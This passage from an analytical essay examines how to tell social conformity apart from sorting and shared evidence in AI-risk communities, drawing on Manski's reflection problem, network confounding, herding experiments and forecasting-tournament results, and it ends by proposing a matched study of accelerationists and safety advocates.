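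A study of X could start with people who describe themselves as accelerationists or safety advocates, and people who write about AI risk but belong to neither camp. It should calculate h separately for follows, reposts and replies, and shuffle labels only among accounts with similar locations, jobs and follower counts. Judges who can't see the writers' names or camps should then rate a sample of replies as friendly, neutral or hostile. If reposts stayed within camps and most replies between camps were hostile, the camps would resemble the two sides of the Dutch dispute. Frequent friendly replies between camps would mean members regularly hear objections from people they don't regard as enemies, even if they repost only their own side.

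## Telling social influence from shared evidence and sorting

Finding all five markers among accelerationists on X wouldn't show that they had influenced one another. The markers are closely bunched estimates, unrelated opinions that go together, little dissent, shared phrases and hardly any friendly contact with the other side. They mostly measure how alike members of a group are, and people can also be alike because they have seen the same evidence or because like-minded people joined the same group. Comparing signed with anonymous answers comes closest to isolating influence, because the researcher randomly assigns who signs. But this comparison only detects opinions that members are hiding, so it misses any they absorbed from the group and now sincerely hold.

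### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem after the way a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell from watching whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes two reasons why members of a group behave alike. With endogenous effects, a person becomes more likely to do something as it becomes more common in the group. With correlated effects, members act alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar circumstances. Correlated effects include both sorting and shared evidence.

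A simplified version of the model in Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) shows why the two are hard to separate:

y = βm + γz

Here y is how worried we expect a person to be about AI on a 100-point scale, and m is the average worry in their group. The variable z is 1 if the person has read a certain report and 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ is the report's direct effect, and β is the strength of the group's influence.

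Suppose everyone in one group has read the report, nobody in another has, and the readers are 20 points more worried. Among the readers y equals m, so m = γ / (1 − β). The report alone could account for all 20 points (γ = 20, β = 0), or it could add 10 points directly, which the group's influence then doubles (γ = 10, β = 0.5). Surveying more people wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers.

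A researcher can start to separate social influence from shared evidence if each group contains both readers and non-readers of the report, in different proportions. With γ = 10 and β = 0.5, non-readers would average 8 points in a group where 80% had read the report, but only 2 points where 20% had. Without influence, they would average zero in both. This works only if the groups are otherwise alike and the researcher knows whose opinions members pay attention to. A forum user, for example, may care more about a private chat with five friends than about the forum's average. Manski showed that researchers can't identify those people from data on behaviour.

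### Hidden traits and friendships

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that knowing exactly who is connected to whom doesn't generally solve the problem either. The paper starts from a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" If Joey jumps, Ian might jump too because Joey's example inspired him, because the two met through a thrill-seeking club, or because the bridge is collapsing. Stopping Joey would help stop Ian only if Joey's example was the reason.

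Their proof uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For two forum users, Ann and Bob, the arrows run:

- from each person's hidden trait, such as distrust of technology companies, to that person's opinion of AI risk every year
- from both hidden traits to the friendship, because similar people tend to become friends
- from each person's opinion one year to their own opinion the next
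- from Bob's opinion one year to Ann's the next, if friends influence each other.

Bob's earlier opinion helps predict Ann's later one even without the last arrow. His opinion is a clue to his trait, their friendship makes his trait a clue to hers, and her trait affects her opinion.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of all users distrust technology companies, friends always share this trait, and nobody influences anybody. Each year, distrustful users have an 80% chance of calling AI risk high, and the others have a 20% chance. If Bob called the risk high last year, his friend Ann has a 68% chance of doing so this year, compared with 32% if he didn't. Controlling for Ann's own previous answer shrinks this difference but doesn't remove it. If Ann called the risk high last year, her chance of doing so again is 76% if Bob did too and 50% if he didn't.

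Shalizi and Thomas found that adding a third person to the diagram, or letting friendships change over time, doesn't help. The researcher has to measure the hidden trait, or at least the parts of it that affect either opinions or friendships.

The direction of follows on X isn't reliable evidence of influence. If Ann follows Bob but Bob doesn't follow Ann, influence should make Bob's opinions predict Ann's better than Ann's predict Bob's. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. One of the conditions for it is that people with followers differ systematically from the people who follow them, which is surely true of prominent accounts.

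*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that people with ties to each other also tend to be exposed to the same things. Two colleagues at an AI company may both become more worried after testing the same unreleased model, even if they never discuss it.

### How little preference sorting needs

Groups can become uniform even when their members are willing to be outnumbered. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) simulated 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, who started out scattered at random across 20 groups. At each step, one person samples ten opinions from their group and moves to another group at random if too few match their own. The groups became almost completely uniform even when people left only if about one in ten or fewer agreed with them.

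Despite the title, the people in the model have a very weak preference for company that agrees with them. In an evenly split group, the chance that nobody in a sample of ten agrees with a given person is about 0.1%, and the chance that at most one does is about 1.1%. Such samples are rare, but each departure leaves the remaining members of the same minority more isolated, so more of them leave. Nobody in the model changes their mind, so influence plays no part in the result.

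The average group has only five members, so many are lopsided from the start, and larger communities may be more stable. Törnberg also thinks the mechanism is unlikely to work in follow networks such as X, where unfollowing someone doesn't make other people more likely to leave. The mechanism could therefore make forum communities more uniform than those on X, even if members of both tolerated disagreement equally well.

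### When demographics look like influence

Two groups can also differ because of who belongs to them. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, in which 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was narrower among the public, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

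If these percentages held in every camp, about 60% of a camp that was 90% men would expect a positive impact, compared with about 50% of a camp that was half men and half women. Someone who saw only the totals might attribute the ten-point gap to each camp's culture. Experts' views also differed by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

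Gender can explain much less of a belief package. Men were also more likely than women to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% against 30%). If gender were the only link between excitement and expecting a positive impact, the two answers would correlate at only about 0.05. This assumes that about three-quarters of the experts were men, the share implied by the overall 56% who expected a positive impact.

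Adjusting for gender by comparing men with men and women with women is the obvious remedy, but it can also hide real influence. Shalizi and Thomas found that when people imitate their friends, and friends tend to be similar, a trait can predict people's choices even if it doesn't affect those choices. If men in AI mostly talk to other men, imitation could have created part of the gender gap. Reporting results with and without the adjustment shows how much it changes them.

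### Designs that can separate the causes

Experiments and repeated surveys can reveal more than a single snapshot because the explanations predict different changes.

| Design | If influence is the cause | If sorting is the cause | If shared evidence is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow people before and after they join | Their views move towards the group's after they join | They held the group's views before they joined | Similar people who see the same evidence but never join change in the same way |
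| Randomise the named author of an argument | Members agree more when the author is on their side | The name makes little difference | The name makes little difference, but a good argument persuades |
| Hide or reveal others' estimates | Only those who see the estimates move towards them | Members agree from the start, and neither half moves | Both halves move alike when news arrives |
| Present both camps with the same new evidence | Members wait for prominent people to react, then follow them | The camp's average changes mainly because people join or leave | Members change their views promptly, whatever prominent people say |

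A gap in beliefs between two groups may have several causes. Suppose 50% of people about to join a safety forum support a pause in AI development, compared with 30% of similar people who never join. A year later the figures are 70% and 35%. Of the final 35-point gap, 20 points existed before anyone joined, which suggests sorting. The other 15 developed afterwards. News that reached everyone can't explain them, but the arguments newcomers read on the forum might, and so might the influence of its members.

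Randomising the name shown as an argument's author helps to separate persuasion from loyalty. Field's reading experiment compared different passages, so it couldn't isolate the effect of a name. The researcher should vary the author's expertise as well as their side, because trusting experts can be reasonable. If members gave more weight to a machine-learning professor than to an amateur, whichever camp the professor came from, they would be treating the name as evidence of quality. Loyalty would be the more likely explanation if they preferred an amateur from their own camp to a professor from the other.

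A researcher could test the effect of seeing other people's estimates by taking two batches of real answers from a community, one averaging 10% and the other 30%, and showing one to a random half of the members and the other to the rest. If the halves then gave different estimates, the numbers they saw must have caused the difference. Asking some members in each half to sign their answers would show whether the effect comes partly from a wish for approval, as in Deutsch and Gerard's experiments.

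Tests of how people respond to new evidence work best when participants predict their responses in advance. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did this when they predicted how much each crux would change their views. Researchers can later compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. They should ask for people's views within days of the news, before prominent members of the group have commented, and again a month later. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could add such questions. A wrong prediction doesn't prove conformity, because people may be poor at predicting their own reactions. A large shift that came only after a prominent member had spoken would be better evidence.

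### Estimates that converge without improving

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) varied whether 144 students in Zurich could see each other's estimates. Groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student answered every question five times from a private cubicle and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw no information about the group's answers, the group's average, or everyone's answers.

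When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's typical estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and these students became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers. They had no reason to seek approval, so most of the convergence probably came from using others' answers as information.

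Initial estimates also seemed less spread out on questions where students knew the group would see their answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy if their answers were far from everyone else's. If so, a study of P(doom) needs to collect initial estimates that people know will stay private.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students became more accurate when they saw others' answers. That is compatible with the group's failure to improve. Suppose the true value is 200 and three people guess 100, 160 and 280, which average 180. After seeing one another's guesses, they say 170, 180 and 190. The average is still 180, but the mean squared error of the individuals has fallen from 6,000 to about 470. This error always equals the squared error of the group's average plus the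 variance of the guesses, so it falls whenever the guesses converge and their average stays the same. However, the range of guesses no longer includes the true value.

Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, used the same rule to defend their conclusion. They warned that an outsider who hears differing answers from a team of confident experts may assume that the truth lies between them. That can be a mistake if the experts have influenced one another, and the mistake is easy to miss because their opinions often stay diverse. A policymaker could make the same mistake when consulting AI experts who all know one another's P(doom).

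Another objection is that the Zurich students saw numbers without reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each question in writing for 90 seconds. Individuals' answers improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while those of students who worked alone didn't improve on any. The spread of answers also shrank on at least 13 questions. So estimates can converge because a discussion was useful. But these tests scored individuals, whose errors tend to shrink with convergence anyway, so they contradict the Zurich result less directly than they seem to.

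The effect of social influence on accuracy probably varies from group to group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on both how far a network centres on a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. We therefore can't infer from either student experiment whether a community with a few famous writers estimates AI risk better or worse than its members would alone.

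### Early votes

Votes on a forum can influence later votes. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly chose some comments to start with a higher rating and others to start with a lower one. Random choice was essential because a good comment may attract both early and later votes without any social influence.

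Raising a comment's initial rating made positive ratings 32% more likely and increased its final score by 25% on average. Lowering it had no overall effect in the long run. Taylor (2013) explains in a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some users followed the negative rating while others corrected it. The team also checked whether a higher rating had merely attracted more generous voters and found little sign of this. But similar users gave a larger share of positive votes when a comment's rating had been raised, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions of comments.

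Sorting and shared evidence can't explain these results, because comments got the higher rating at random. But rating a comment takes much less commitment than forming a view on extinction. The herding also varied in strength by topic, so it might be stronger or weaker for posts about AI.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, disputes the common assumption that such herding lasts. A worse option keeps its lead only if the next person is at least as likely to choose it as the people before them were. Suppose 15% of people would choose it on their own, but by accident 95% of the first group do. If people in the next group give equal weight to their own preference and to the crowd, 55% will choose it. When the two groups are the same size, its overall share falls to 75%, which leads still fewer people to choose it, and so on. In Asch's experiment,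 even a unanimous majority persuaded people only 37% of the time. Van de Rijt found signs of recovery in six earlier experiments, and in a new, longer one the better option eventually won every time.

This is a good reason to doubt that a few early votes could determine a community's opinion of AI risk for years. But van de Rijt's argument assumes that unpopular options stay visible and that nobody punishes people for choosing them. Forums often display low-scoring comments less prominently, and dissenters may leave. The argument also treats the "better" option as the one at least half of people would choose without seeing others' choices, so self-correction would return a community to what its members would have thought independently, which could still be wrong.

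### Resolved forecasts as an outside check

If social pressure had badly distorted one side's judgement, its forecasts should be less accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

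Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
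| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts did better than superforecasters here but worse on some climate questions. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

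The shared error about AI shouldn't be treated as a sign of copying, because people working alone from the same evidence could easily have guessed too low. Both groups had much of the same evidence, since the same benchmark results were available to everyone in the months before ChatGPT. Loyalty to one camp can't explain the error either, because the two groups disagreed sharply about extinction but were wrong about AI in the same direction. The organisers could check the private forecasts from the first stage. If those were just as low, the tournament's discussions didn't cause the error.

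The AI results are some evidence that the experts understood the pace of progress better. If we multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, the four outcomes together were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But this calculation treats the questions as independent, and rapid progress in language models probably led to all four outcomes. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four.

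These results provide little evidence about who is right on extinction, since participants' short-run accuracy didn't correlate significantly with their estimates of long-run risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so people who expected little change scored well. Expecting little change doesn't help much in judging an event without precedent. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

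Even that answer will mainly test beliefs about how soon powerful AI arrives. Suppose two people both see an 80% chance of AI far more capable than humans by 2100. One thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 30%, so their overall estimates of extinction risk are 0.8% and 24%. If new results convince both that such AI is certain to arrive by then, their estimates rise to 1% and 30%, which still differ by a factor of 30.

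## Comparing optimist camps with safety communities

No known study measures conformity in both camps. The evidence is scattered, and most of it covers only one camp. In the table below, "towards" means the evidence suggests conformity, and "against" means it suggests independence. Empty cells mean there are no usable data.

| Marker | Safety communities | Optimist camps | Same instrument for both? |
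|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched estimates | Against, weakly: experts' estimates hardly converged in the 2022 tournament | | No |
| Correlated but unrelated opinions | Unclear: Field surveyed too few safety researchers | | No |
| Low dissent | Mixed: members overestimated each other's alarm in AE Studio's surveys, but they disagree openly on forums | | No |
| Shared phrasing | | Towards, weakly: labels and slogans that nobody has counted | No |
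| Networks of like-minded people | Towards, weakly: 83% of co-authorships stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics | | No |

All but one of the table's entries are about the safety communities, so the table can't show which side conforms more. An empty cell isn't evidence that a group's beliefs are independent.

### Four kinds of optimist

The optimist column would be fuller if it included everyone who thinks the risk is low. But "optimist" can refer to at least four groups of people:

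- accelerationists, who use the name themselves
- investors and executives who fund or run technology companies
- academics who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe
- superforecasters who gave low estimates.

The first two groups overlap. According to The New Atlantis, Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among those drawn to e/acc. But executives as a whole are not an optimist camp. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scored 14 texts by seven technology leaders for excessive trust in technology. Andreessen's two texts were extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm, while a 2023 text by Dario Amodei of Anthropic leaned heavily the other way.

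Many academic sceptics have had little contact with the debate. In Field's survey, 70% of academics either had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Accelerationists define themselves against AI safety, so they have probably seen more of its arguments than academic sceptics have, even if they engage with them only to ridicule them.

Expecting AI to be safe is different from wanting it developed faster, so superforecasters with low risk estimates don't necessarily support acceleration. In a comment on the LessWrong post *winning the power to lose*, Adam Kaufman points out that not all accelerationists think the risk is close to zero.

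Researchers can't use data on academics and superforecasters to measure conformity among accelerationists, because conformity is the effect of a particular group on its own members. Even if every superforecaster reached a low estimate of AI risk independently, an accelerationist could have adopted the same estimate from a group chat.

People with low estimates of P(doom) can also disagree about almost everything else. *AI Discourse Analyzed*, an exploratory project described on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to summarise the views of about 740 X accounts and sort them into five groups. One group wants to reach AGI by scaling up current methods. Another thinks those methods will never lead to AGI and that AI is already doing serious harm. Members of both groups might give a low P(doom), but it would be odd to put them in the same camp. Comparing only two sides leaves out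 many people, as the title of *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests.

### Arguments about optimist camps

The case that accelerationists conform starts with the memes they share and the labels they display. DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes them bonding in group chats over memes and shared scorn for "decels" and "doomers". Studio Dirt, an online publication, interprets the "e/acc" in people's profiles as part of an urge among very online people to adopt ever more niche labels. That interpretation fits the evidence that profile labels spread through contact.

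In her blog post *what is up with eacc*, Katja Grace guesses that some people adopted the name "e/acc" mainly to troll, because it makes them look like villains. Slogans from people who don't mean them would be evidence of conformity in speech but not in belief.

Critics also point to financial incentives. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the technology industry's beliefs about superintelligence cult-like. Maréchal notes that SpaceX's pitch to investors relies heavily on the claim that superintelligence is close, and that people who believe this can see building it quickly as both a moral duty and an investment opportunity.

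Commercial interest could bias people without any social conformity. Two investors who own shares in the same AI company have the same motive to play down its dangers even if they have never met. In Manski's terms this is a correlated effect, like shared evidence. Pérez-Urbina found that 10 of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main driver of progress. People who sell or finance technology might well write that without copying one another.

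Maréchal's criticism also applies to much of the safety community, which shares one of the beliefs in question, that AI is the most transformative technology ever. Their main disagreement with optimists is about whether the transformation will go well.

Accelerationists arguably conform less because they are loosely organised and varied. Studio Dirt counts at least seven offshoots of the label. In an informal Twitter poll reported by The New Atlantis, accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. Commenters on *what is up with e acc*, the LessWrong version of Grace's post, mention radical leftists who favour acceleration and people who think an AI aligned with today's powerful institutions would do more harm than an unaligned one. The movement's founders say they are rebelling against a monoculture in the technology industry.

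The poll is the most useful of these because it gives some evidence that the label doesn't come with a full set of political opinions. If it did, its users should lean one way. But anyone on Twitter could have voted, and left and right are only one dimension, so accelerationists could still agree on everything to do with technology. The offshoots could reflect real disagreements, or they could just be more labels to adopt. A lack of formal organisation doesn't protect people much from social pressure, since they can face plenty of it in group chats. The founders could also have copied one another while rebelling together.

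Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) provide better evidence of variety in *Why They Disagree*, which applies the same method to optimists and pessimists. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 2018 to 2026 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, and to group each side's arguments about existential risk by the causal story behind them. They found 38 stories behind 87 optimistic conclusions and 32 behind 106 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, appeared in 14 arguments, and the most common optimistic one, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, appeared in ten.

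Based on the counts for all 70 stories, two randomly chosen optimist arguments rely on the same story about 3.3% of the time, compared with about 5.1% for two pessimist arguments. The optimists' arguments were therefore more varied.

This could easily happen without any difference in conformity. The usual case for catastrophe has several steps, including that AI will overtake humans, that it will have harmful goals and that nobody will be able to stop it. Everyone who makes the case has to defend much the same steps, but critics can each reject a different one. Koçak and colleagues also used language models to distinguish one story from another, and some of the pessimistic stories overlap. The speakers were podcast guests, not a sample of either camp, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the guests argue as they do.

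### Arguments about safety communities

Critics say the safety communities are too close-knit. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share methods and a commitment to preventing catastrophe, and have overlapping sources of funding. In From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, Brian Chau, who campaigns against AI safety laws, recalls "identical patterns of debate" at effective altruist conferences. When Chau presented evidence that AI progress was slowing, people replied with hypotheticals such as an AI that improves itself.

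Chau put the same objection to people who had read the same literature, so we should expect similar replies. The replies would be better evidence of conformity if people outside the community who also worry about AI had given more varied answers. Chau took the replies as a sign that these people ignored evidence, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI. Chau also mentions that effective altruists paid for Chau's travel "just to disagree with them", which would be unusual for a conformist group.

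Common funders could matter more. Chau names the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn as major backers, and Scientific American reports suspicions that effective altruist money influenced the framing of the AI Impacts survey. Researchers whose salaries depend on a few people who think the risk is high have an obvious incentive not to publish doubts. But funders also choose researchers who already agree with them, which is sorting rather than conformity. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one could help separate these effects. Both groups should start with similar views, so if the winners became more worried over the next two years and the others didn't, the money or the contacts that came with it would be a likely cause.

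The claim that members defer to or misread one another has better support, including Garfinkel's criticism of deference to Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers' mistake about AGI in AE Studio's surveys. But the effective altruists surveyed in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also underestimated how much their community valued people skills and a strong work ethic. Few people would hide that they value hard work, so some of these misjudgements may not come from fear of dissent.

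Defenders of the safety communities can point to two habits that should reduce conformity. The first is stating probabilities. Disagreement is hard to see when two people both call the risk "serious", but easy to see when one says 5% and the other 60%. However, the Zurich experiment suggests that published numbers also give newcomers something to copy.

The second habit is public self-criticism, such as Sempere's essay on social pressure and Garfinkel's on Yudkowsky. Members also disagree under their own names. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, one voter favoured regulation heavy enough to make progress very slow, but thought it acceptable to do safety work at one of the safer AI companies. These examples show that dissent is possible, but not how common it is or what consequences dissenters face. Members are probably least willing to change their minds about the belief that gives the group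 its purpose.

Commercial interests don't clearly separate the camps either. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If so, money could push some safety advocates towards milder views than they would otherwise hold, while pressure from other members pushes them towards more alarming ones.

### Why a single score misleads

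Combining the five markers into one conformity score for each camp would be convenient. Suppose researchers rate two camps from 0 to 100 on each marker, with higher numbers meaning more conformity.

| Marker | Optimist camp | Safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched estimates | 20 | 40 |
| Correlated but unrelated opinions | 50 | 50 |
| Low dissent | 40 | 60 |
| Shared phrasing | 90 | 50 |
| Networks of like-minded people | 70 | 80 |
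| Average | 54 | 56 |
| Average with phrasing counted twice | 60 | 55 |

The safety community looks slightly more conformist if all the markers count equally, and the optimist camp does if phrasing counts double. Either weighting is defensible, and data couldn't settle which is right. The rating for bunched estimates would also depend on whether the researchers measured spread in percentage points or odds.

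Pérez-Urbina's study shows how much weights can affect a text's score. A sentence that expresses a core belief, such as that technology drives all progress, counts twice as much as one that merely stresses efficiency. In Pérez-Urbina's example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences of the first kind and four of the second, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points per thousand words. Other points for and against bring the overall score to 5. With equal weights, the 8 would become 5 and the overall score would fall to 2, if everything else stayed the same.

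Deciding what to count is just as difficult. Under the same scheme, an author who answers a worry about AI with a counter-argument scores as more devoted to technology, however good the argument is, so the score partly measures disagreement with the critics. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that the weights are a choice and warns against treating the scores as objective measures of anyone's beliefs.

The two sides may also understand the same question differently. Bayeslord, for example, described alignment work as "reliability engineering". An accelerationist and a safety researcher might both say in a survey that alignment research is valuable but hold different beliefs about it. The accelerationist might be thinking of software that works as intended, and the safety researcher of an AI that could take over.

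Optimists and pessimists contradict each other more often on some topics than on others. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about existential risk, but in only 26% of pairs about AI's effect on human relationships. In the other 74% of the relationship pairs, both conclusions could often be true. Questions about extinction are therefore a better basis for comparing the camps than questions about AI companions.

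Lastly, a group that studies itself more will produce more evidence against itself. Suppose two camps are equally conformist, and each study has a 30% chance of finding a sign of conformity. If researchers carry out ten studies of the first camp and one of the second, they should expect to find three signs of conformity in the first and probably none in the second. Something like this has happened with AI, since much of the evidence in the scorecard comes from surveys, polls and essays that people in or near the safety communities produced.

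### A fair comparison

A matched study would collect the same data from both camps in the same way:

1. Recruit both camps from the same place. X is the obvious choice, and Axios reports that live technology shows there attract an audience of AI insiders, so an invitation on one might reach both sides. Ask people which camp they belong to, how involved they are and whether they use the label seriously. Then match them by job, age, location and number of followers.
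2. Recruit a comparison group outside AI, such as active supporters and opponents of nuclear power. If their unrelated opinions are just as strongly correlated, the AI camps are no more conformist than other groups with strong views about technology.
3. Give everyone the same questions, after members of both camps have agreed on the wording. Define terms such as "alignment", and ask separately how dangerous AI is and how fast companies should develop it.
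4. Have outside judges rate how closely each pair of opinions is related, and publish the ratings before collecting any answers.
5. Pair each question about a person's own view with one about their community's, and have a random half of each camp sign their answers.
6. Ask for permission to collect participants' posts, follows, reposts and replies. Classify replies as friendly or hostile, as Keuchenius and colleagues did. Votes are less reliable, because Zhang and colleagues found pro-AI and anti-AI communities on Reddit using voting and reporting against each other.
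7. Repeat the survey a year later, and include people who have joined or left in the meantime.
8. Report the five markers separately.

*AI Discourse Analyzed* could supply some of the accounts, because it used data on who follows whom. But it started from about 50 accounts that one person picked by hand, so searching for everyone who uses a camp's labels would be fairer.

### How many people it would take

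Suppose two unrelated opinions correlate at 0.3 in one camp and 0.5 in the other. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Correlations don't vary evenly from sample to sample, so statisticians first convert each one with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

This turns 0.3 into 0.310 and 0.5 into 0.549. The number of people needed in each camp is then

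n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) / (0.549 − 0.310)]² + 3

which comes to about 276, or 552 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both correlations are uncertain. Without it the answer would be about 140, but that is enough only for comparing one camp with a value that is already known. Showing that a single correlation is above zero takes far fewer people, about 85 for a correlation of 0.3 and 29 for one of 0.5.

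If a quarter of participants dropped out before the second wave, the study would have to recruit 368 people in each camp to end with 276. If vague questions made 30% of the variation in each answer noise, the correlations would shrink to 0.21 and 0.35, and the study would need about 680 people in each camp even without dropout.

Finding enough accelerationists may be the hardest part. *AI Discourse Analyzed* covers 740 accounts in five groups, an average of 148 per group, which would be too few even if everyone in a typical group replied. Averaging the correlations over many pairs of unrelated opinions would reduce the noise and the number of people needed. The benefit depends on how much the pairs overlap, which a pilot survey could measure.
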